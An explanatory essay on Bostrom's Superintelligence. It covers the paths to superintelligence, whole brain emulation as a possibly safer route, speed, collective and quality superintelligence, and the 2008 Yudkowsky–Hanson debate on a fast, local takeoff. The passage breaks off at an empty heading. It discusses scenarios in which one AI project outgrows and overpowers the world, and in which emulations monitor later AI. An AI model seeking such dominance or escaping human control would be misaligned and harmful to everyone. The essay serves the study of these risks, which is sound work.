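Bostrom assesses the paths at the end of the chapter (pp. 50–51). He thinks AI will plausibly reach superintelligence first, although nobody can tell how long that path is. Emulation has some chance of being quicker and will very probably succeed eventually. Biological enhancement is clearly feasible, but it is slow and would produce only weak forms of superintelligence. Brain–computer interfaces look unlikely to produce it at all. Networks and organisations might produce a weak form of collective superintelligence in the long run, but will more probably just help people solve problems, including how to build intelligent machines.

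Experts disagreed sharply about emulation when Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the groups otherwise gave very similar answers, but 46 per cent of a group interested in artificial general intelligence chose emulation, while none of the respondents from among the hundred most-cited AI researchers did.

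Bostrom is more confident that humanity will reach superintelligence because there are five possible paths, and if one fails, the others may still work. But he expects all of them to end in machine superintelligence, since cleverer or better-organised people would build intelligent machines sooner. The argument for danger in chapter 8 would therefore still hold if chapter 2 had covered only AI. The variety of paths matters more for the later chapters on an economy of copied minds and on the order in which technologies arrive.

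### Earlier lists

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named four of the five paths, all except emulation, in his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity". He listed computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect.

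In the late 2000s, the Singularity Institute had its own list on a web page called "What Is the Singularity?". It named AI, brain–computer interfaces, biological augmentation of the brain, genetic engineering, and detailed brain scans followed by computer emulation. The page described these as technologies that people often mentioned. Of Bostrom's paths, the list left out only networks and organisations. Between them, Vinge and the institute had named all of his paths years before the book.

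"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Muehlhauser and Salamon of the Singularity Institute, classifies something narrower. A draft that Muehlhauser posted in December 2011, *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, names three types of human-level AI: programs that their authors largely understand, programs that they don't, and brain emulations. One reader objected that an emulation is just a program of the second type. The draft presents emulation as mainly an engineering problem, and so perhaps easier to predict than other AI. It bases this on a 2008 report by Sandberg and Bostrom at Oxford.

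Bostrom had long considered several routes too. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he left open whether a superintelligence would be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. So neither *Superintelligence* nor Yudkowsky introduced the idea of many paths. The book adds a thirty-page comparison of them, which Bostrom ends by saying he expects AI to reach superintelligence first. People at the institute expected the same.

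### How emulation would work

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report, *Whole Brain Emulation*, grew out of a workshop that the FHI held in Oxford in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. The list of participants includes Hanson but not Yudkowsky, Salamon or Shulman.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward behavior, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was gone.

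Making an emulation would take three steps.

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. The workshop's consensus was that the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. This destroys the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning a living one would be much harder.
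2. **Translation.** Software corrects distortions in the images, fills in missing data and traces each cell from slice to slice. It then identifies the synapses, which are the connections between neurons, and estimates how strongly and in what way each one acts. The result is a database of the brain's parts, to which neuroscientists add equations for how parts of each kind behave.
3. **Simulation.** A computer runs the equations for all the parts together. The emulation also needs a body, either simulated or robotic, and something to perceive, since people who are deprived of sensation or movement start to lose mental abilities within days.

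Emulating a brain would not require understanding how it produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each one changes from moment to moment would be enough, and that intelligence would emerge from these as it does in the original. Bostrom therefore thinks emulation depends more on better equipment than on new theory.

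The hypothesis requires what the report calls scale separation, which means that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, finer detail must stop mattering to how the larger parts behave. Computers have this property, so an engineer can reproduce an old machine by copying its logic without modelling the currents in its wires. Turbulent fluids lack it, and if brains are like them, emulation is infeasible. The report lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was for levels four to six, which run from networks of firing neurons to the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two participants suspected that early emulations would have to go down to protein complexes.

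How suddenly emulation arrived would depend on which capability came last. If computing power came last, researchers would emulate worms, then insects, then mice as computers improved, and society would have time to prepare. But if the ability to interpret the scans or model neurons came last, computers would already be powerful enough, and a small project might get from simple animals to people quickly. Sandberg and Bostrom called this a "surprise scenario".

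### The field in 2025 and 2026

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reported that the technology for brain emulation might be ready around the middle of the century, with wide uncertainty. Researchers have since made more progress on scanning than on the other two steps. Zanichelli and colleagues report several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Much of the saving comes from AI that traces cells through the images, so progress in AI is also advancing emulation.

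Mapping a mouse brain is still very expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging all 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million, and that having people check the software's tracing of them would cost another $7–21 billion.

Wiring diagrams also leave out much of what an emulation needs. Most contain little information about the molecules that determine how a synapse behaves, and nobody can yet reliably work out what a neuron does from its structure. Sandberg and Bostrom named this as one of the main uncertainties in 2008. Recording from living brains could fill the gap, but no one has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Models of the roundworm reproduce some of its behaviours, and computers have simulated networks of very simplified neurons close to the size of a human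 brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulation of a human brain is "likely a few decades away". Ordinary AI has advanced far faster, as Bostrom thought it probably would, and people interested in emulation now tend to ask whether it can arrive soon enough to matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence, and whether it would then make the arrival of superintelligence safer.

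### The institute on emulation as a safer route

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson had considered what would happen if emulation arrived before human-level AI, but he was mainly interested in the society that would follow. The institute's staff asked whether emulation would make AI less dangerous.

Yudkowsky was sceptical that people could get to superintelligence by improving human minds. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he compared it to turning a bird into a Boeing 747 by small changes, each of which has to leave the bird able to fly. Building the aircraft from scratch would be easier. The comparison applies to emulations too, since they copy a brain that nobody designed for upgrading.

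He still hoped that emulation would come first. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon describes an informal poll at a workshop held with the institute's 2009 conference. The vast majority of participants, including Yudkowsky and Hanson, who disagreed about much else, thought that emulation would allow a safer route to general AI. The dissenters were building general AI themselves.

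Salamon's 2011 abstract lists three ways in which emulations could help.

- Psychologists already know a good deal about people, so society could choose suitable candidates for emulation and design institutions for them in advance.
- Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier for them to monitor later, less human AI.
- They would have more time to think for each unit of computing power, so they could design AI by understanding it and would have less need of brute force.

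In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon explained the last of these with Yudkowsky's joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. This happens because computers keep improving while people don't. Emulations would speed up along with computers, so they could keep pace with the danger. Salamon also stressed that a world of emulations would not last, because if human researchers can design AI, emulated ones can design it faster. She thought the odds of a good outcome were "probably better" with emulation than without it. She was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first, because better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI.

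In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), Shulman considered the further difficulty that early emulations might be useful without being mentally stable, loyal or humane.

After its 2011 conference, the institute held a two-day workshop on strategy and published a short report. According to passages quoted in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion, the participants estimated a roughly 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if AI came before emulation. Despite this pessimism about AI, their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation research. The deciding reason was that such research would bring machine superintelligence sooner, by one route or another, and leave less time to prepare.

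In the same discussion, a member of the institute wrote that its researchers and the FHI's had spent "thousands upon thousands of hours" in conversation, and that much of the strategy work the two had done over five years was going into Bostrom's forthcoming book. Almost none of that work had been published, so publication dates will often fail to show who thought of which strategic idea. The book's material on strategy is therefore better described as "joint work" than as "repackaging".

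### Would emulation first be safer?

Bostrom considers three supposed advantages of emulation over AI in chapter 14 and has doubts about each (pp. 242–245).

One argument for brain emulation is that people already understand how human minds perform. Bostrom accepts this for faithful copies, but their owners would soon start to modify them, and nobody knows how an altered brain would behave. Designers could also build an AI to be easy to understand, whereas nobody designed the brain that way.

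Another argument for brain emulation is that emulations would inherit human values. A faithful emulation would, but a cruder one might lack the original's feelings and scruples and still be good enough to earn money. Shulman raised a similar worry in 2012. Bostrom adds that even a perfect copy would be only as good as the person copied, and people are often not very nice.

The remaining advantage is a slower takeoff, which would give people more time to respond. Bostrom is not sure why it would be slower. Perhaps emulations would use computers inefficiently, leaving less spare hardware for them to expand into, or perhaps they would be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group on the book, suggests in *Superintelligence 27* that an emulation transition might even be the faster one. An emulation that almost works is of little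 use, so its economic value could go from nearly nothing to enormous in one step. The surprise scenario in Bostrom's 2008 report supports Grace's doubt. Bostrom also sees a drawback to a slow takeoff, because it makes a multipolar outcome more likely.

Salamon had made two of the three points, those about understanding and values. She did not rely on a slow takeoff, and several of her reasons depend on emulations being very fast.

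Bostrom gives several reasons for thinking that emulations could handle the later arrival of AI better than people would. The jump from fast, numerous emulations to AI would be smaller than the jump from people to AI, and minds closer to the AI in ability would have a better chance of controlling it. The leading group could also have much more time to think. If a project were six months ahead of its rivals and its emulations thought 100,000 times as fast as people, they would have 50,000 years of thinking time before anyone caught up. Salamon makes a similar argument using the United States' four-year lead in building the atomic bomb. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would get four thousand years of thinking time from the same lead.

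These figures cover only thinking time. At 100,000 times human speed, a one-day computer experiment would seem to last about 274 years, so the emulations would have to make progress mostly by theory. That would suit Salamon, who thought deep understanding was safer than trial and error. A more serious objection in the LessWrong discussion was that emulation would give extra time to everyone who had it, including people building AI carelessly, so it would help only if careful people led the field. Another participant replied that a group that dominated emulation would have no strong reason to rush on to AI, to which someone answered that it might do so out of "natural stupidity."

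### Two risks against one

If emulation comes first, humanity has to survive two transitions, the arrival of emulations and later of superintelligent AI, whereas if AI comes first, humanity probably has to survive only one. Bostrom thinks emulation would on balance make the AI transition safer, but he finds it very unclear whether this would outweigh the additional danger from the emulations.

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose that the emulation transition carries a 15 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and that having emulations halves the risk from AI from 40 to 20 per cent. Humanity must survive both risks, so the total risk is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32 per cent, compared with 40 per cent without emulations.

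| Risk if AI comes first | Risk from the emulation transition | Risk from AI after emulation | Total risk if emulation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5% | 19% |
| 40% | 15% | 20% | 32% |
| 80% | 15% | 40% | 49% |

*All figures are invented for illustration.*

Under these assumptions, people should want AI to come first if they think it is fairly safe, and emulation if they think AI is very dangerous. Bostrom reaches the same conclusion without numbers. He thinks the emulation-first route is attractive only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI, even after allowing for the chance that humanity will be wiser by then.

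### The risk of getting neuromorphic AI instead

Even people who would prefer emulation to come first may have reason not to fund it, because the research could lead to neuromorphic AI, which copies some features of brains without emulating any person. Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases like this, where developing one technology tends to bring another with it (pp. 236–238). Researchers working toward a full emulation would learn how parts of the brain process information, and AI developers could use those findings long before anyone had emulated a whole person.

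Bostrom regards neuromorphic AI as the worst of the three kinds of machine intelligence. *The technological landscape*, a paper by Daniel Eth that builds on Bostrom's book, explains that such a system would be messier than an AI built from scratch, and therefore harder to align, and would lack the human values that a faithful emulation might keep.

The idea of this coupling predates Bostrom's 2014 book. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted it among the benefits of emulation research that partial results could be useful for AI, for instance if the circuits of the cortex turned out to work as a general learning system. Participants in the institute's 2011 workshop instead saw the coupling as a danger and thought that neuromorphic AI would probably come before emulation. Bostrom agrees with them in the book.

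One person in the LessWrong discussion found this hard to believe, arguing that knowing how to simulate neurons isn't enough to arrange them into a mind, just as knowing how transistors work isn't enough to write an AI. Another answered that evolution has already made neurons suitable for producing intelligence, that the brain is a working example to imitate, and that people will be able to copy its simpler parts before they can copy the whole.

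Whether emulation research is worth promoting depends heavily on how likely this spill-over is. In the middle row of the table, AI first carries a risk of 40 per cent and emulation first a risk of 32 per cent. If neuromorphic AI would carry a risk of 50 per cent (a figure that is invented, like those in the table), a campaign for emulation that is equally likely to produce emulation or neuromorphic AI leads to a risk of 41 per cent, slightly worse than having no campaign. The campaign would have to produce emulation more than about 56 per cent of the time to be worthwhile. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is more pessimistic, arguing that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad, and that a research programme which makes any progress is much more likely to end up in that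 range.

Bostrom therefore gives only conditional support for promoting brain emulation. He thinks the case for it is stronger for people who doubt that humanity can solve the control problem unaided, and who worry less about neuromorphic AI, multipolar outcomes and a second transition. The institute's workshop advised against promotion more clearly, but called its advice a best guess and admitted many shortcomings in how it collected opinions. The two positions are close, and neither is firmly held.

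The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later wrote in *Whole brain emulation* that work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and if the research makes emulation substantially more likely to arrive before them. The second condition is now harder to meet because a human emulation is probably decades away.

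## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In chapter 3, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence, such as a human brain emulated on a fast enough computer, would outthink any living person, though humans could in principle have all the same thoughts. A quality superintelligence, such as an AI built on an unfamiliar design, might have ideas that no human could have. A collective superintelligence would be superior because it combines a large number of minds.

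- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. By "much" Bostrom means something like several orders of magnitude (p. 53).
- A collective superintelligence is a large group of smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system in many very general domains (p. 54).
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind (p. 56).

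### A thousand years in nine hours

A mind running a million times as fast as a person's would get through a thousand years of thought in just under nine hours, since a thousand years contain about 8.8 million hours. At ten thousand times human speed, a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon (p. 53). Bostrom slightly exaggerates when he adds that it could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, because a one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter.

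Because the physical world would seem so slow, a fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects or through very small machines, which can move faster than large ones. Bostrom's notes cite the engineer Eric Drexler's 1992 work on nanoscale machinery and Hanson's 1994 idea of seven-millimetre robot bodies that move at 260 times normal speed. Distance would also matter more. Light needs about 0.067 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which a mind with a million-fold speedup would experience as more than 18 hours. Fast minds working together might therefore want to run in the same building.

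Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Drexler for the claim that a million-fold speedup is physically possible. Yudkowsky (2013) sets out the reasoning in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation gives off roughly a million times as much heat as physics requires. Thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world could therefore go about a million times faster, completing a year's worth in 31 seconds.

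A humanlike mind might not be able to stand this. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of experience at a million-fold speedup. Bostrom concedes in a note that it might go mad or fall into a rut, and that with a fixed number of neurons it would eventually have to forget something for each new thing it learned (p. 271).

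### MegaEarth

Collective intelligence is more familiar, since firms, universities and countries already have it. They do best on problems that people can split into parts, then work on and check separately. Small improvements would not turn them into a superintelligence. Bostrom thinks that even a 50 per cent increase in the world's population would fall far short (p. 55).

To illustrate collective superintelligence, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's communications technology and a million times today's population, or about seven quadrillion people (p. 56). If one person in ten billion is a genius on the level of Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such geniuses would be alive there at once. Bostrom expects that new ideas would appear "at a furious pace".

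In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for the online reading group, Phil Goetz objected that the assumptions determine the number of geniuses but not the pace of discovery. Europe produced Newton when it had fewer than 200 million people, and ancient Athens produced Aristotle with perhaps a few hundred intellectuals. Using four lists of important advances, Goetz estimated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. He concluded that the scientific community can only notice and absorb so much, however many people contribute. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One participant, who had worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment there had been much harder than the one before.

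Yudkowsky shares some of Goetz's pessimism. He suspects that social factors dilute the average scientist's contribution about as fast as science can add scientists. If he is right, MegaEarth might have 700,000 Einsteins but not make much more progress in physics than Earth. Bostrom's example would still hold under a milder version of the objection. If the rate of discovery grew only with the square root of the population, MegaEarth would still make discoveries a thousand times as fast as Earth.

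Bostrom allows that a collective superintelligence could be unwise. It could run businesses and invent technologies brilliantly but neglect an existential risk and collapse after a short burst of growth (p. 55).

### Minds that are better in kind

Quality is the hardest of the three to define because nobody has experience of a mind above the human range, so Bostrom uses examples of minds that lack some human ability. Elephants and whales probably have more computing power in their brains than people do, and ants live in large, well-organised societies, but none of these animals can plan or reason abstractly as people can. The difference must therefore lie partly in how human brains are built. He also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes although their minds otherwise work normally. Ordinary musical ability seems to need specialised circuitry as well as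 general intelligence, so there may be other talents that all humans lack because they don't have the circuitry (p. 57). A quality superintelligence would surpass people by at least as much as people surpass chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky puts more weight on this kind of difference than on the number of minds. He observes that people have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and seem to get far more than four times the practical benefit from it, though he warns against drawing a simple lesson about brain size. He also compares human engineers with natural selection. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of a hundred thousand, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

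### Three hard cases

Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence compares an intellect with the best individual human minds (p. 52). A large firm might pass that test in many fields, since it can do things that no individual can. His definition of collective superintelligence also requires the group to far outperform today's organisations. One member of the reading group found this confusing, because the threshold then depends on the kind of thing being discussed and on the date. Bostrom himself says that present-day humanity comes close to qualifying by the standards of the Pleistocene (p. 55). Another member answered that Bostrom mainly cares about something outside humanity that could overpower it, so it matters little to him how the definition classifies Wal-Mart.

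In 1998, Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences because they aren't intellects, and that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014, he treated the difference between such groups and a superintelligence as one of degree. His earlier objection still has some force because organisations are slow. Sotala (2012) notes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a firm can hire more people to think in parallel but cannot make any of them think faster, and that it becomes less efficient as it grows.

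A fast emulation of one person is a clear case of speed superintelligence. It remains one even if it runs on thousands of processors, because Bostrom counts intellects rather than processors (p. 271). It is less clear whether enough speed would amount to quality superintelligence. Vinge thought not, and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

A million copies of one mind, all running at human speed, are a collective. In a year they do as much thinking as a single mind with a million-fold speedup, but they may get much less done. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a program runs on many processors. If a fraction *f* of the work can go on in parallel, *n* processors finish it 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one. Treating each copy as a processor gives these results:

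| Share of the work that copies can divide | Speedup from a million copies |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99.9% | 999 times |
| 99.9999% | 500,000 times |

A single mind with a million-fold speedup would finish all four jobs a million times faster. The formula overstates the speedup from copies because it ignores the time they spend communicating. But it also assumes a job of fixed size, and in practice a larger team can often take on a larger job, as Sotala points out. Copies also have an advantage over a firm's employees because they could share one goal and would have less reason to compete with each other. But they would start with the same blind spots, so they would lack the variety of perspectives that Bostrom counts among a collective's strengths.

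In the reading group's post, Katja Grace doubted for similar reasons that "collective" is a separate kind of intelligence. A baker can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones, but hiring assistants is only a way to do those things. Apart from the variety that a group brings, she could think of nothing a collective could do that a comparable fast mind couldn't do at least as well. Bostrom's own account also makes the distinction less clear, since he says a collective could become so tightly integrated that it turned into a single mind of higher quality (p. 56).

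### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms of superintelligence by their direct and indirect reach (pp. 58–59). A system's direct reach covers the problems it can solve as it is. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do after building better minds. For example, a speed superintelligence might spend a subjective century designing a quality superintelligence, and then use that system to solve problems it could not solve alone. Bostrom concludes that the three forms have equal indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two.

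By the same reasoning, present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it can ever build any form of superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this, but thinks any of the three forms could create the other two much sooner than people could create the first superintelligence. Indirect reach does not depend on how long the process would take or whether the system would survive to complete it, so it is of little use for predicting who would win a contest.

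The three forms of superintelligence have no fixed ranking by direct reach, because a very fast mind may beat one of slightly better quality. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must be done in order, and collective superintelligence helps most with work that can be divided. Bostrom thinks quality is in a vague sense the most powerful, because some problems may be out of practical reach for any number of ordinary minds. The parts of such a problem might all depend on one another, so that nobody can check one part before the rest is done, or the problem might need concepts too deep for a human brain. For example, Marcel Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and an office building full of hack writers probably couldn't have produced its equal. Bostrom suggests that some strategic thinking and some scientific breakthroughs may be similar, and that philosophy may progress so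 slowly because human brains are badly suited to it.

Bostrom says these are guesses, and they apply only to loosely organised groups of ordinary minds. A collective could still solve such problems by first making itself more intelligent.

The AI systems of 2026 are hard to sort into the three forms. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science ("Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). One agent working continuously would have needed about a century to do the same number of hours. The agents were a collective, but each may also have been faster than a person or better at mathematics, and the result doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. Bostrom expected some of this difficulty, writing in a note that speed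 and quality are hard to tell apart in an AI that isn't modelled on a brain (p. 274). Mathematics suits a collective because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. Choosing the method is harder to divide among agents, and Live Science reported that credit for the method was disputed. Success in mathematics alone would not make the agents a collective superintelligence, because Bostrom requires superiority across many very general domains.

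### Where the three forms came from

The distinction between speed and quality comes from Vinge. In 1993 he called a mind that merely thinks fast "weakly superhuman" and contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", which would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Bostrom credits him in a note, though he misremembers the term as "weak superintelligence" (p. 270). Vinge also had a version of the collective form, since he suggested treating a well-connected team as a "combination organism".

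Bostrom was working on the distinction before the Singularity Institute existed. In *Genius dogs*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human or a dog brain would become superintelligent if it ran fast enough. He argued that a person with enough time and scrap paper can carry out any computation by following simple instructions, and so could run a superintelligent program by hand. He then proposed, as a joke, doing the same with twenty uploaded poodles, which would vote on each step and receive an electric shock for disagreeing with the majority. In the book he repeats the serious part of the argument and says it doesn't settle much, because a person of below-average intelligence could learn to follow the instructions but for all practical purposes could not discover general relativity (pp. 271–272).

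By August 1998 Bostrom had defined weak and strong superintelligence in nearly Vinge's terms, using Vinge's dog example and adding that the line between the two might not be clear-cut. His short answer in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) contains elements of all three forms. He wrote that humanity could solve more problems by adding people or connecting them better, that machines would be faster, and that their "qualitative" advantages might matter even more than their processing power.

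The institute's writers discussed many of the same advantages without using these categories. Sotala's paper sorts the advantages of digital minds by source: better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Serial speed would fit under Bostrom's speed form, copying and shared goals under the collective form, and new mental modules under quality. Sotala's best example of a quality advantage is Yudkowsky's 2007 idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive the structure of computer code as directly as people see shapes and colours.

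Sotala's paper resembles the list of digital minds' advantages at the end of Bostrom's chapter (pp. 59–61) much more than it resembles the three forms of superintelligence. Both lists include faster components, easy copying, shared goals, direct transfer of skills or memories, and purpose-built mental modules. Bostrom also calculates that nerve signals are too slow to cross a brain larger than about 0.11 cubic metres and return within ten milliseconds, while an electronic brain could be the size of a dwarf planet. The chapter's notes don't cite Sotala, whose paper extended one he had given at a conference in 2010, before Bostrom's manuscript began to circulate. But Sotala credits a 2004 paper by Bostrom with the idea that minds could hand over their skills to shared modules.

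The classification therefore mostly organizes known ideas, which came mainly from outside the institute. Vinge supplied the division between speed and quality, and Bostrom had adopted it by 1998. The book adds a definition of each form and puts collectives on the same footing as single minds. It also compares the forms by their direct and indirect reach, which none of these earlier works does. Yudkowsky would probably disagree with Bostrom about how much a larger population could achieve, but not about whether machines could far surpass people.

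The case for danger in chapter 8 doesn't depend on which form superintelligence takes, since any form could threaten humanity if it had the wrong goals. Bostrom notes that even one of the digital advantages he lists would suffice for his argument if it were large enough (p. 273). The three forms matter more in chapter 14, where his suggestion that emulation might bring a slower takeoff relies partly on distinguishing quality from speed or numbers (p. 243).

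## One dominant power or many

The argument for danger in chapter 8 depends more on the number of superintelligences than on their form, since a superintelligence with several equals could not shape the future alone. In the last weeks of 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about whether one project could get far enough ahead to have no equals. Yudkowsky called this "foom", and Hanson calls it a "local explosion", in which one small project quickly outgrows the rest of the world.

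### The 2008 debate

In December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a "fast, local increase in capability" was likely at some point in the development of AI. "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and he expected the AI to end up far more capable than anything else around.

Yudkowsky's main argument was that self-improvement would feed on itself. People have improved their tools for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI that could redesign itself would also become a better designer, so each improvement would help it find the next. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that split caused an average of 1.0006 others to split, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died out. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would likewise either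 fizzle or run away, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He called this narrow middle case the "soft takeoff keyhole".

Feedback explains why growth might be fast, but not why it would be confined to one AI. Yudkowsky argued that an AI's discoveries about its own design would be of little use to AIs with other designs, much as chimpanzees could not copy the improvements in human brains. He also thought an AI could make a lot of progress without trading with anyone.

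Hanson agreed that machines would eventually overtake people and that the economy might then grow enormously faster, but he doubted that one project would capture the growth. He thought that progress comes mostly from many small improvements by different people, and that intelligence depends more on accumulated knowledge and skills than on one clever design. Innovators usually sell their inventions, or the inventions leak, he argued, and a project that kept everything to itself would have to match the whole world's progress alone. Farming and industry had both sped up growth greatly without a single farm or factory taking over.

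To make the point, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It tells investors that its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon stop selling them and outgrow the world economy. Hanson thought sensible investors would want a very good reason to believe this. He added that Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in 1968, had similarly led a group that used its own tools to build better ones, and that the group didn't even take over the computer industry. Yudkowsky answered that the tools had done little to improve the brains of the people using them, so most of the feedback was missing.

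Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson was over which past event AI would resemble. Yudkowsky compared AI to the evolution of human brains, which let one species dominate the rest, while Hanson compared it to farming and industry, which other people could learn.

The debate later became a free e-book, which also includes a transcript of their in-person debate. In *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that if superintelligence came at all, it would come gradually and in many places, as Hanson thought. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. He pointed out that even clever people who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't seem to get any smarter. This is weak evidence about AI, since those people can't rewrite their own brains.

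### The takeoff equation

In chapter 4 Bostrom turns the question of speed into a formula (p. 65):

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose a team puts in 10 units of effort a month and recalcitrance is 5, in invented units. The system then gains 10 / 5 = 2 points a month. It would gain 4 if the team doubled its effort or if recalcitrance halved. Bostrom calls the formula "merely qualitative" because nobody has said how to measure these quantities.

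The effort to improve a system can come from the system itself, the project that owns it, or the rest of the world (p. 75). At first the system contributes almost nothing. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which it contributes more than everyone else combined. After that, any gain in ability adds substantially to the effort that produces the next.

The system's growth rate then depends on how recalcitrance changes. In one of Bostrom's examples, recalcitrance halves whenever the system's capability doubles (pp. 76–77). The table compares this with two less favourable assumptions. All three cases start at the crossover with the same rate of improvement, and outside effort stays constant.

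| When capability doubles, recalcitrance | Time to double capability | Time to multiply it by a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| halves (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| stays the same | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| doubles | 15 months | 2,100 years |

In Bostrom's example, the second doubling takes 4.7 months and the third takes 2.7. Capability would become infinite after 18 months if the system did not reach physical limits first. In the bottom row, the same equation gives a takeoff longer than most countries' recorded history. Yet the time to the first doubling differs by only eight months across the three cases, so it would be hard to tell from early progress which one was under way.

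The equation alone therefore can't show that a takeoff would be fast. Bostrom gives several reasons to think that recalcitrance would be low, or that effort would rise quickly enough to overcome it (pp. 68–74).

One reason an AI might improve quickly is that plenty of computing power may already exist when someone writes the right software. A project whose program ran on a personal computer could scale it up thousands of times for a million dollars. A new AI might also have a great deal left to read. Bostrom imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads far faster, and masters the Library of Congress within weeks. A single missing insight may also be holding up the whole field, in which case an AI could jump from well below human level to well above it. He expects a project that shows spectacular promise to attract more money and researchers, until the machine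 can do most of the work.

Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, but that a slow one "cannot be excluded" (p. 77).

In *Superintelligence 6*, the online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant found this case weak. The participant argued that spare hardware and unread text could each give only a one-off boost, that developers had probably used up both already, and that faster computers would help every software project, not just AI. That left only the expected increase in effort to support the case. The point about text has held up, since developers now train language models on much of the internet long before the models reach human level.

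In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage reports two other doubts. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster, which is a problem for an equation that divides effort by difficulty. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that the complexity of problems might grow exponentially and stop machines and people at a similar level. Brundage thinks Bostrom's book shows that an intelligence explosion deserves serious study but "hardly settles the issue".

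### Whose terms they are

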